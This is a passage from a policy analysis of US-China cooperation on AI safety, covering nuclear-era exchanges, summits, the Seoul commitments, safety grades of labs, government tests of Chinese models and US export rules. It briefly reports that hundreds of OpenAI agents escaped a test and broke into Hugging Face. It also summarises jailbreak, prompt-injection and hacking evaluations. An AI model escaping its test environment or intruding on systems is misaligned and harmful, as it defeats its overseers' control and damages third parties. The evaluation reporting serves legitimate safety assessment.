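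These methods would have been little help in designing a better bomb. But the official programme was only part of much wider contact between American and Chinese scientists that had begun in the 1970s. Hecker believes that the Chinese visitors were more interested in how Americans ran their nuclear research than in what they had built. Knowing how to run a good laboratory stays useful long after information about a particular weapon is out of date. The Chinese weapons programme seems to have later adopted the American approach of maintaining weapons without nuclear tests, which combines old test data with simulations and new experiments. It also set up its own graduate school.

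Hecker offers this history as an answer to Americans who think China succeeded mainly by stealing secrets. It also gives critics of cooperation a stronger argument than theft does. If the most valuable thing visitors learn is how good researchers work, a list of forbidden topics won't stop them from learning it. AI labs have much of this kind of knowledge, such as how to tell early that an experiment isn't worth continuing.

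In 1999 a panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah concluded that China had also obtained classified information about American warheads through espionage, and that this had probably sped up its weapons work. The panel thought China was more likely to have used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The joint projects cannot have been the source, because they began in 1997, two years after an informant revealed the leak to the CIA. Earlier visits are harder to rule out, although nobody has proved the accusations of spying at Los Alamos. The panel advised the government to weigh the benefits of scientific contact, but the Cox committee's report on Chinese espionage had already made such contact politically toxic, and the exchange between the weapons laboratories ended.

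Cooperation with China's civilian institutes resumed, and its effects on safety are easier to see. Before the 2008 Olympics, American laboratories and Chinese agencies improved the physical protection of 11 facilities near the venues. Together, these facilities held 7 million curies of radioactive material. In 2016 the two countries opened a nuclear security training centre near Beijing. Hecker, who has visited China about 40 times, says safety and security practices have changed dramatically.

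Hecker is less consistent about the weapons sites. He writes at one point that the Americans aren't sure how much the weapons complex adopted, and later that cooperation greatly improved security at all Chinese nuclear sites. He also proposed much of this work, so he is not a neutral judge. The evidence for better security at civilian sites is stronger.

China's weapons institutes, meanwhile, began working with Russia's in 1992, mostly on science relevant to weapons, and were still doing so in 2020. American caution therefore left the United States with less insight into the Chinese programme without depriving China of outside help. American help could still have benefited China, since the United States had conducted 1,054 nuclear tests and China 45 or 46. Hecker accepts that China had more to learn from an exchange.

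Official cooperation on nuclear security has since stopped. NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, still brings experts from the two countries together. They met at the training centre near Beijing in July 2026.

### The Westinghouse reactors

Critics point to the American company Westinghouse and its AP1000 nuclear reactor. In Force Distance Times, de la Bruyère and Picarsic describe how a 2006 agreement put the AP1000 at the centre of China's nuclear energy programme. They say that entities tied to the Chinese government stole technical designs and other data from Westinghouse over the following decade. By 2020 China had a state-owned competitor.

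However, Westinghouse had agreed to hand over a significant part of its intellectual property to a Chinese state-owned company to win an order for four reactors, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2016). In 2024, a Chinese version of the reactor was under construction next to working AP1000s at Haiyang, as Yanliang Pan notes in a history of nuclear diplomacy between the two countries.

The alleged theft involved a smaller part of the technology. In 2014 the U.S. Department of Justice accused a Chinese hacker of stealing specifications for the AP1000's pipes and pipe supports in 2010, while Westinghouse was still negotiating technology transfers. China denied the charges the next day, according to POWER's *U.S. Charges Chinese Hackers for Attacks on Nuclear and Solar Firms*. A SecurityWeek article argued that China had no need to steal technology Westinghouse had already agreed to provide.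 But the hacker also allegedly took executives' emails, which could have helped the Chinese side in the negotiations.

China did get a safer reactor design from the deal. If an AP1000 loses power, gravity and natural circulation can cool it for about three days without operator action. This protection is part of the reactor's design, so Westinghouse could not have supplied it without also supplying the technology. Whether China's nuclear industry as a whole became safer is disputed. New Paradigms Forum's *Competitive Strategy vis-a-vis China* argues that Chinese officials put expansion ahead of safety and that regulators couldn't keep up. Hecker credits American cooperation with helping China build a modern regulatory system. Both may be right, since a regulator can have modern rules and still be overstretched.

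The case shows that a company may give up valuable technology to win a large order. It is a weaker argument against exchanging test methods, because the reactor itself was for sale. The closest equivalent in AI would be giving a Chinese lab an American model along with its safeguards. Goldstein and Salib's joint lab would do something like that, but most proponents of safety cooperation don't want to.

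### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

Microsoft Research Asia, which Bill Gates set up in 1998, shows what can happen when a company shares research experience without asking for anything on safety in return. Its first head, Kai-Fu Lee, later founded the Chinese AI company 01.AI. Bucknall and colleagues call Microsoft Research Asia the most prominent American venture of its kind in Chinese AI software.

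In 2015 a team led by Kaiming He at the laboratory introduced deep residual networks. Neural networks process information in layers, and networks with many layers had been hard to train. The team added a shortcut around each group of layers, so that those layers only had to learn a correction to their input. This made much deeper networks practical, and today's large language models use the same idea.

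China gained experienced researchers, but it is difficult to say how many it would have had if Microsoft had never come to Beijing. Some would have trained abroad instead, and some of those Microsoft trained later left China. Kaiming He moved to the United States, where he worked for Facebook and then MIT. His team at Microsoft also published its results, so American labs benefited from them as much as Chinese ones. Bucknall and colleagues write that ventures like Microsoft's gave China's technology industry a significant boost, though their main example is semiconductors.

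The laboratory shows how much knowledge people carry with them, but it was not a safety project, so it offers no evidence that exchanges make AI safer. In 1981 Louis Rosen, a physicist at Los Alamos, similarly advised China's vice premier to send hundreds of the best young scientists abroad every year, for at least a year each, so that they would absorb the conditions in which science does well. A Chinese researcher who spent a year at an American safety institute might learn to test models more carefully, and would probably also learn how to get better performance from them.

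### Narrowing an exchange

Americans who want to share safety methods can reduce the spillover by restricting what they share. Under the break-even rule, this helps only if the restriction doesn't reduce the safety benefit by more than it reduces the spillover.

One option is to discuss only published results. A Chinese lab could read these anyway, so it would gain only the extra explanation it got in conversation. This also avoids much of the legal risk, because US export rules largely exclude fundamental research intended for publication, whereas showing controlled technology to a Chinese visitor can count as an export. But some of the most useful safety knowledge is unpublished. For example, developers say little in public about how they test whether a model can help with biological weapons, and a lab that is new to such tests can easily misread the results.

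RAND prefers to avoid technical subjects and discuss risk management, incident reporting and the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND was writing in January 2025 required some form of it. But a lab that agrees on a threshold still needs a way to find out whether its model has crossed it.

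Experts could also share the method of a test without its sensitive content. For a biology test, they could explain how to recruit novices, divide them at random into groups with and without a model's help, and compare their success at a harmless laboratory task. They would withhold the dangerous questions and the techniques for getting a model's best answers. Without those techniques, though, a lab may underestimate its model's abilities. For example, a model might score 35 percent with ordinary instructions and 60 percent with expert ones. A lab that treated 50 percent as dangerous but knew only the ordinary instructions would conclude that the model was safe to release.

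A secure testing system could avoid that problem by keeping both the questions and the model private and reporting only a score. Bucknall and colleagues note that early versions suggest this is possible. In 2000, American and Russian scientists tried a similar approach to checking nuclear material, using equipment that gave only yes-or-no answers and hid the measurements. But a lab that receives only a score has to trust a rival's test, and it learns that its model is dangerous without learning why, which makes the model harder to fix.

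One-way disclosure, as with the locks in the 1960s, needs no visitors or joint software. The Americans would choose what to reveal, and the Chinese lab could not use the exchange to hide a backdoor or ask awkward questions. However, the Americans would not learn whether the lab had used the method and would get nothing in return. The lab might also distrust a gift from a competitor. Mao Zedong dismissed Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology, as hypocritical propaganda.

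Restricting the topics can also exclude the people whose work matters most. When the State Department limited the exchanges of the 1990s to nonproliferation and nuclear material, Los Alamos lost the close contact it had built with China's weapons scientists. The two sides could not discuss the safety of the weapons themselves, where an accident could have been catastrophic. When Hecker tried to revive the exchange in 2004, Hu Side, a former head of the Chinese weapons programme, told him that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related subjects. The rest had little reason to take part. An AI exchange open only to the people who write safety frameworks could likewise leave out those who decide how to train a model and when to release it.

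## Recognition and official talks, and whether Chinese labs have become safer

Recognition means treating a Chinese lab or the Chinese government as a responsible partner in AI safety, for example by inviting it to a summit or accepting its signature on a shared pledge. It involves no chips, customers or research methods, so it is unlikely to improve a Chinese model directly. Critics think it can still help China by earning its labs the trust of foreign customers, giving Beijing influence over international rules for AI, or making labs look more careful than they are.

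### The Bletchley invitation

In November 2023 Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and invited China. Former prime minister Liz Truss asked her successor, Rishi Sunak, to withdraw the invitation. She argued that Beijing saw AI as a means of state control and a tool of national security, and she doubted that China would honour anything it agreed to there. Sunak thought a serious AI strategy had to include at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. He kept the invitation, but his government reserved some sessions for like-minded countries.

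Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) lists China's signing of the Bletchley Declaration among the country's diplomatic steps on AI. The signatories acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, but they took on no specific duties. China had almost no commitments to break, so the episode couldn't show whether Truss was right about China's reliability. It is equally poor evidence that recognition makes anyone safer.

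There is little evidence that recognition has won Chinese labs foreign customers. The American companies in the House report chose Chinese models for price and quality. Airbnb and Anysphere used models from Alibaba and Moonshot, neither of which was among the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by February 2025. A hospital or bank might care more about a developer's reputation for safety, but nobody seems to have measured this.

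Influence over rules is more plausible. A government that helps draft a joint statement can remove words it dislikes and later cite the result in support of its own policies. This mattered little at Bletchley because the text was so general. It would matter more in negotiations over a binding standard, such as one that sets the tests a model must pass before a company can sell it abroad.

The worry about cover has the best evidence behind it. Part of the problem is that the Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". A Chinese safety test can mark a model down for criticising the Communist Party as well as for explaining how to make a weapon. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on catastrophic risks but warns that key parts of the Chinese state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A Western government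 that praised the whole approach would lend some approval to censorship. A lab can also sign a promise and ignore it.

### Zhipu after Seoul

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further than the Bletchley Declaration. According to MLex (2025), each company promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would assess its models' risks and when it might not deploy a model. The deadline was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Zhipu was the first Chinese company to sign.

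In January 2025, a month before the deadline, the US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List, accusing it of helping to modernise the Chinese military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis (Cash, 2025, *Chinese AI-related firm Zhipu says strongly opposes inclusion in US export control*). According to Geopolitechs, the company also said the listing would not substantially affect its business because it had its own core technology.

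That prediction has held up fairly well. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) puts Zhipu's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says that revenue has doubled every year since 2022. The company listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a valuation of $7 billion, and by July it was worth about $65 billion. It might have grown faster with easier access to American chips.

In June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, Zhipu still had not published the framework it had promised, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the Seoul commitments, though compliance elsewhere was also patchy. The listing is a weak excuse for Zhipu, because a company doesn't need American chips to write down its rules for releasing a model, but it may have weakened Zhipu's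 motive to do so.

If Zhipu signed to gain cover, it didn't get much. Washington still listed the company eight months later, and Zhipu's promise made it easier for critics to show that it had fallen short.

Other Chinese companies could see that signing brought no protection from American sanctions. At the time, MLex's *Addition of China's Zhipu to US entity list to hit international cooperation* (2025) expected the listing to damage cooperation. Two months later the Commerce Department also listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research centre in China's network of AI safety institutions. The department was acting on concerns about military ties, not safety work, but a Chinese executive could reasonably conclude that cooperating with foreigners on safety brought companies no benefit in Washington.

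The evidence that Zhipu's listing discouraged anyone is mixed. MiniMax and 01.ai, two smaller Chinese developers, joined the Seoul commitments about three weeks after it, although they may have decided earlier. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent chose a domestic version of the commitments instead, but they and 14 other companies signed it in December 2024, before the listing, so they can't have been reacting to it. Zhipu itself kept talking to foreigners about safety, and was the only one of the three Chinese companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index to answer the institute's survey.

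The host of a future summit could make recognition worth more by inviting only companies that had published a framework. That rule would exclude Zhipu, but a European host might hesitate to enforce it because it would also exclude Mistral, France's leading AI company, which came last in the index.

### The official dialogue of 2026

After the Geneva meeting of May 2024, the two governments did not formally discuss AI risks for two years. But the meeting was less of a failure than McGuire's account suggests. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits it with leading to an agreement later in 2024 on the importance of human control over nuclear weapons.

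President Trump and President Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official AI dialogue. Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as terrorists, and expected them to begin within four to eight weeks. They began after four months, on September 20, when Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that could threaten national security.

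After the Trump-Xi summit, the White House announced that the two sides had agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another exchange by November, according to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026). But Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, note that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Trump also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition, Bessent says* (2026). At a meeting in Shenzhen in November, the two leaders agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

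An incident channel could be useful because a malfunctioning AI system can look like a deliberate attack. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. If they had broken into a Chinese bank, officials in Beijing might have suspected the US government. Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, warns that such confusion could worsen a crisis. With a channel, American officials could tell Beijing within hours that the agents had escaped a test and OpenAI was shutting them down.

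Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, told Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that officials need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and a procedure for emergencies for the alert mechanism to work. Bessent did not explain how it would operate. Lim and Kok point out that AI companies have no part in it, although a company would often be the first to know about a problem. Earlier direct lines have a poor record. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

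The official talks give the Chinese government some standing as an equal but almost nothing that would improve a Chinese model. They also require nothing of Chinese labs, so a lab could publish a dangerous model without breaking any promise its government had made in the talks.

The United States does not seem to have traded chip access for the dialogue so far. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the September talks left out export controls on chips. The subject was also absent in May, which MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributed partly to Beijing's reduced urgency as China became more self-sufficient. Yet looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The two leaders' wider negotiations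 could therefore still produce the trade that critics fear, even if the AI officials never discuss it.

### Do talks give Washington useful intelligence?

Some former American officials argue that the dialogue would help the United States even if China never changed its conduct. Jeannette Chu handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010. She said in July that talking shows Americans where Chinese AI is going and what has succeeded or failed, Chow reports. She asked whether the United States really wanted to lose its chance to understand, and even exploit, Chinese vulnerabilities.

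This is a good argument to make to a sceptical Congress, but it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less. It is also hard to check, because anyone who learned something valuable would probably keep it secret. The benefit seems to depend on who attends. The American experts in Geneva met diplomats and can't have learned much about Chinese models. Hecker learned a lot about Chinese nuclear security in the 1990s because he visited the facilities and met the scientists who ran them.

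Talks between AI experts would inform both sides. Chinese participants would learn which risks worry American developers and perhaps which tests they trust. This seems a minor drawback, since American labs already publish long reports on their models' dangerous abilities.

### China's other sources of standing

Western recognition matters less to a government that can get recognition elsewhere. In July 2026 China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg says the organization appeals to developing countries by promising to share AI rather than leave it to a few American companies. Pakistan, a founding member, told the UN Security Council in September that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology".

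American officials seem to take the new organisation seriously. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the White House was drafting plans to make countries choose between the American and Chinese camps and stay out of Beijing's framework. If the two governments are competing for the same members, a Western invitation that praised China's role in AI safety could help Beijing recruit them. This is the clearest way recognition might add to Chinese diplomatic power, though nobody has shown that it has.

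The organisation also suggests that Beijing wants to help write the rules rather than join a system that others designed. Concordia AI summarises the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who supports exchanges on testing and incident reporting but says China would not accept rules "defined unilaterally by the US". *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China. Beijing may therefore see an invitation to adopt American standards more as a demand than a reward.

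Even so, China has made some effort to win foreign recognition. It launched the China AI Safety and Development Association alongside the Paris summit in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' safety institutes. The association has prominent leaders, including the former diplomat Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. But when AI Frontiers examined it later that year, it had no dedicated staff or budget and no website in Chinese. Its main job was to represent China abroad, and it was not set up to do much testing. International recognition can evidently encourage a country to create a safety body, but the body may do more diplomacy than safety work.

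Chinese companies showed less interest in American attention in July 2026, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission sent a delegation to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai. It was the commission's first such visit in seven years. Officials, think-tank experts and business representatives met the delegates, but leading technology companies did not. The commission's vice-chairman, Mike Kuiken, called this "itself a data point", according to Razdan (2026), in *Chinese tech firms' 'snub' to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*.

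The companies' refusal to meet the commission is weak evidence about the value of recognition. The commission was gathering material for a report to Congress on China's military, economic and technological development, so a company had more to lose than to gain from a meeting. The visit also came as the United States was accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models. Analysts thought the refusal reflected that Beijing was becoming more selective about AI diplomacy. If so, the companies' own wishes may not have mattered much. A better test would be whether they turned down a place at a summit or in a respected industry body.

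### How safe are Chinese labs now?

Proponents of inducements assume that outside engagement can change how Chinese labs behave. If so, three years of summits, commitments and unofficial talks should by now have led to some improvement.

The broadest comparison is an index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the dangers of AI. Seven outside reviewers, including one from Beijing, graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence from before June 3, 2026. The table shows three of those areas.

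| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 (score out of 4.3) | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- |
| Zhipu | D | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba | D- | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- |
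| xAI | D | F (0.65) | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | No grade | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Zhipu and DeepSeek both did worse than in the previous edition. All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers the tests for severe risks that safety commitments are supposed to lead to. But xAI and Mistral also received failing grades overall, so nationality is a poor guide to safety. The institute says that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models become too dangerous. Western companies are therefore relaxing norms that they are asking Chinese labs to adopt.

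The index largely measures what companies disclose, so a lab that tested its models carefully but published nothing would get a poor grade. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not answer the survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

Government tests measure the models directly. CAISI downloaded Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after its release in June and ran it on its own servers. The model refused most of 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. But it worked on all 10 realistic exploit-building tasks that had no openly malicious purpose, so a hacker can get help by leaving out the criminal purpose. The lack of an openly malicious purpose probably also explains why SaferAI, with different tasks, found no refusals at all.

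In biology, GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive questions than the American models did but fewer than other Chinese models. It also resisted hijacking well, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to make an AI agent do something harmful. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded, and GLM-5.2 resisted newly developed attacks for longer than the other open-weight models did, though not for as long as the closed American models.

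These comparisons are partly between open and closed models. OpenAI and Anthropic run extra filters on their own servers, which CAISI left on when it tested safeguards. Zhipu can't add such filters to a copy of its model on someone else's computer. The comparison is still fair for users of a downloaded model.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 did worse. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from building exploits or attacking a simulated company network. The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, and finished the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The testers published these results on July 23, days before Moonshot planned to release the weights.

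Concordia AI's annual report covers more Chinese developers. According to Thorbecke, it found that only five of the ten leading ones had published safety test results with any model in the past year. She also reports its finding that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Concordia AI had counted nearly 15 such papers a month in the six months before its spring 2024 report. However, many of the researchers work at universities, and a paper doesn't show that any lab has changed what it does before a release.

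Concordia AI also tests leading models itself. Its *AI Safety in China* reports that in the results for early 2026, safeguards against misuse improved while protection against loss of control stagnated. By August, Concordia AI's risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed an important threshold. A lab can improve its safeguards and still release a more dangerous model than before if the model's abilities grow faster than the safeguards improve.

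### Two more careful releases

The clearest changes came after the index's reviewers had finished collecting evidence. On August 14 Zhipu announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Until then, Zhipu limited the model's most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users, KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reported. Zhipu also published the model's scores on two hacking tests, having reported no such scores for GLM-5.2.

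*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* points out that OpenAI and Anthropic permanently keep similar restrictions on their most capable hacking models. Zhipu released its model's weights once testing was over, so anyone could then download the model and remove its safeguards. The delay gave defenders two weeks to prepare.

Moonshot's reduction of Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability may last longer, because removing a model's refusals doesn't automatically restore an ability the developer has weakened. Someone could still train the model to hack again, but this takes more skill than removing refusals. Moonshot had released Kimi K3 only about three months earlier, so its practice changed quickly.

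### What caused the changes?

No study isolates the effect of Western offers on Chinese labs' safety practice. A good one would compare labs that received an offer with similar labs that did not, using the same tests before and after the offer. This would be difficult because there are only about ten leading Chinese developers, and most of them face the same regulators and read the same foreign research.

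Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments and Alibaba did not, yet their overall scores on the index differ by only 0.01. Signing is one of the 37 indicators, so even this difference may overstate the effect of signing. A comparison of two companies is weak evidence, but if signing had greatly changed Zhipu's conduct, the gap would probably be larger.

Zhipu's delay of GLM-5.3 is hard to attribute to a Western reward. The company was on the Entity List, and there is no sign that anyone offered it anything to wait. It also announced the delay five weeks before the first meeting of the official dialogue. Zhipu may have copied OpenAI and Anthropic, which already limited access to their best hacking models. If so, Western labs influenced it by example, without any concession.

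The Seoul commitments may also have had an indirect effect. The Carnegie Endowment found that the domestic commitments of December 2024 use similar language, including promises to test for severe threats and be open about what models can do. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent therefore adopted similar terms although they had not signed at Seoul. Proponents can fairly count this as a success for international norms. But DeepSeek was missing when Chinese companies renewed the domestic commitments in July 2025, and by 2026 it had a failing grade and no published safety framework.

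Chinese regulation probably explains more. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the grades of all three Chinese companies mostly reflected their regulatory environment and owed little to their leadership. The grades fit this. Zhipu and Alibaba scored only slightly below Google DeepMind on current harms, which includes watermarking, and Chinese law requires companies to label AI-generated content. They failed on risk assessment, where the Seoul and domestic commitments are voluntary. But DeepSeek did worse than both on current harms under the same laws, so regulation can't be the whole explanation.

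The state has also started to pay more attention to severe risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* reports that the state's main testing institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), added frontier risks to its safety tests in February 2026. Companies can register for CAICT's assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that earlier tests by a state-affiliated think tank had found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against use in hacking, so Chinese labs were hearing about this weakness from a domestic source as well as from CAISI.

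It is less clear how much Chinese leaders worry about losing control of AI. Xi mentioned the danger in a speech at a Shanghai conference in July, apparently for the first time about AI specifically. But DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* questions whether this shows concern about the risks that worry AI safety researchers. The think tank that tested the coding models also ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger was not near. This may help explain why safeguards against misuse have improved more than protection against loss of control.

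The labs have commercial reasons to be careful too. KrASIA describes cybersecurity as a new selling point for Zhipu, and a company that sells security software would suffer if its model became known for criminal use. Zhipu is also a public company that plans a second stock listing, in Shanghai. Moonshot has begun to compete for paying customers, and some of them will ask about safety.

Foreign criticism may have contributed at Moonshot. The British and American testers reported in July that Kimi K3 would help with hacking, and by October the company was measuring and reducing that ability in its next model. The timing suggests a link, but Chinese regulators were also active then. If the foreign tests influenced Moonshot, they did so by exposing a problem, without an invitation or any other reward.

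Western governments have also helped by giving tools away. When the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for severe risks in 2025, it used Inspect, the British AI Security Institute's free testing software. AI Frontiers reports that the laboratory's choice of risks and methods had also moved closer to British and American practice. Britain had made no agreement with the laboratory and asked for nothing in return.

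## What US law lets companies and universities offer

BIS controls dual-use American goods, software and technical information through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Under these rules, an American company could give testing software to a Chinese lab without a licence if it published the software for everyone, as Britain's AI Security Institute did with Inspect. It would need a licence to send the same program privately to Zhipu, and officials usually refuse such licences.

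A person who deliberately breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years, and BIS can fine a company for an honest mistake. Lawyers at companies and universities therefore have good reason to turn down even an exchange that is probably legal.

### What someone sends, and to whom

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists questions in a fixed order: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what the recipient will do with it, and whether anyone involved is supporting a weapons project. An exporter also has to check whether the regulations apply at all, since they mostly don't cover published software and information.

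The Commerce Control List names the items BIS is most concerned about, including advanced AI chips. A chart shows which of them need a licence for which countries. Items that are subject to the regulations but not on the list fall into a category called EAR99 and usually need no licence for China. An unpublished program that scores a model's answers to safety questions would normally be EAR99, so an American company could usually email it to Alibaba without a licence.

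It could not email the program to Zhipu, because Zhipu is on the Entity List. For most Chinese companies on that list, the licence requirement covers everything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, including EAR99 items.

The Entity List restricts only what people send to a listed company, whereas the Treasury's strictest financial sanctions forbid almost all dealings with their targets. An American can legally talk to Zhipu's engineers, download its models and pay for its services. The list therefore blocks a private gift of safety software to Zhipu but apparently allows a cash prize for good safety results, even though Zhipu could spend the cash on anything.

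In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but it suspended the change that November. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) keeps the suspension in place until January 10, 2027. Until then, a legally separate subsidiary that isn't itself on the list counts as an ordinary company, provided that it doesn't pass what it receives to its parent. The rules might therefore change partway through a year of joint work with such a subsidiary.

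### What the lab will do with it, and who is helping

Even an EAR99 item needs a licence for some uses, including work on weapons of mass destruction and certain military intelligence activities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) explains how this applies to AI. A company may need a licence to supply advanced chips to a cloud provider that will use them to train models for Chinese companies. A cloud provider may also need one to start training such models on chips it already owns. In both cases, the requirement applies if the company knows that the model will be used for one of the restricted activities.

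The statement also covers help from a "US person", which includes American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies and anyone in the United States. A US person may need a licence to provide any support or service that could help train such a model. According to A&O Shearman's *AI diffusion rule rescinded*, these requirements can apply even when the activity involves nothing on the Commerce Control List.

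This rule could apply to safety work, because a consultant who teaches a Chinese lab to train its model to refuse dangerous requests is assisting with the training of a model. The work is legal without a licence if the consultant has no reason to think that military intelligence will use the result. But "knowledge" in these rules includes awareness that such use is highly probable, and any army can get an open-weight model. The Chinese military asked for DeepSeek in its July tender. That doesn't prove that an intelligence unit uses it, but a cautious lawyer might well ask BIS before letting a client work on DeepSeek's next model.

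### Visitors and deemed exports

Under US law, an American who shares controlled technology with a Chinese visitor in California makes a "deemed export", whether the visitor hears it in conversation, reads it in a document or sees source code on a screen. US permanent residents don't count as foreign. For other visitors, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) goes by their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

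A Chinese citizen can see EAR99 technology without a licence, so the deemed export rule rarely affects visitors working on ordinary safety tests, though it would affect one who wanted to see how engineers design an advanced chip.

A visitor from Zhipu is a harder case. If the visitor comes on Zhipu's behalf and takes home unpublished methods, BIS could easily treat Zhipu as the recipient and require a licence. It is less clear whether BIS would do so if the visitor has taken unpaid leave and joined a university project as an individual. The visitor may also be refused a visa, because a 2020 presidential proclamation bars many Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to organisations that support China's military.

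### European labs and foreign-made goods

American items remain subject to the regulations when resold from one foreign country to another. A foreign product can also fall under them if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent for exports to China. A separate provision, the foreign direct product rule, covers some goods that contain no American parts because the manufacturer used American technology or equipment. For example, the regulations apply to Nvidia's chips wherever they are shipped, even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan.

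European labs depend on those chips, so American law limits what they can offer too. A French company would need US permission to rent thousands of Nvidia chips to Alibaba. It has more freedom to share its own research. If Mistral's staff developed a testing method in Paris, US rules would not normally apply when they shared it with a Chinese lab, though European export controls might. If the method included unpublished code from an American partner, Mistral would need a US licence to pass that code to Zhipu. Any American on Mistral's staff would also have to obey the limits on support by US persons.

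Following the rules does not fully protect a European company. The May 2025 statement warns that foreign companies may be added to the Entity List for training models that could support the forbidden uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs".

### Published information and fundamental research

Information counts as published once it is available to the public with no restrictions on passing it on. A journal article, a conference talk and a free download all qualify. So does a manuscript that an author sends to a foreign co-author or reviewer with the intention of publishing it. An American and a researcher from Zhipu can therefore write a paper on model testing together, as long as they mean to publish what they exchange. The exclusion does not cover some encryption software, even after publication, and US persons still may not use public information to help a weapons project.

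The regulations also do not cover fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. Both company and university research can qualify.

A single contract clause can remove the exclusion. Suppose Stanford and Alibaba study how to detect deception in AI models. If both are free to publish, the results are outside the regulations from the start. Alibaba can ask for a short delay to check that the paper doesn't reveal its trade secrets or spoil a patent application. If it asks for a right to veto publication, or if Stanford agrees to keep the results confidential, the exclusion no longer applies. This may not matter for an ordinary lab, because EAR99 results can go to China anyway, but sending the confidential results to a listed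 lab would require a licence.

The exclusion also covers only what comes out of the research. Unpublished code that an American company brings into the project is still subject to the regulations, and so is any hardware.

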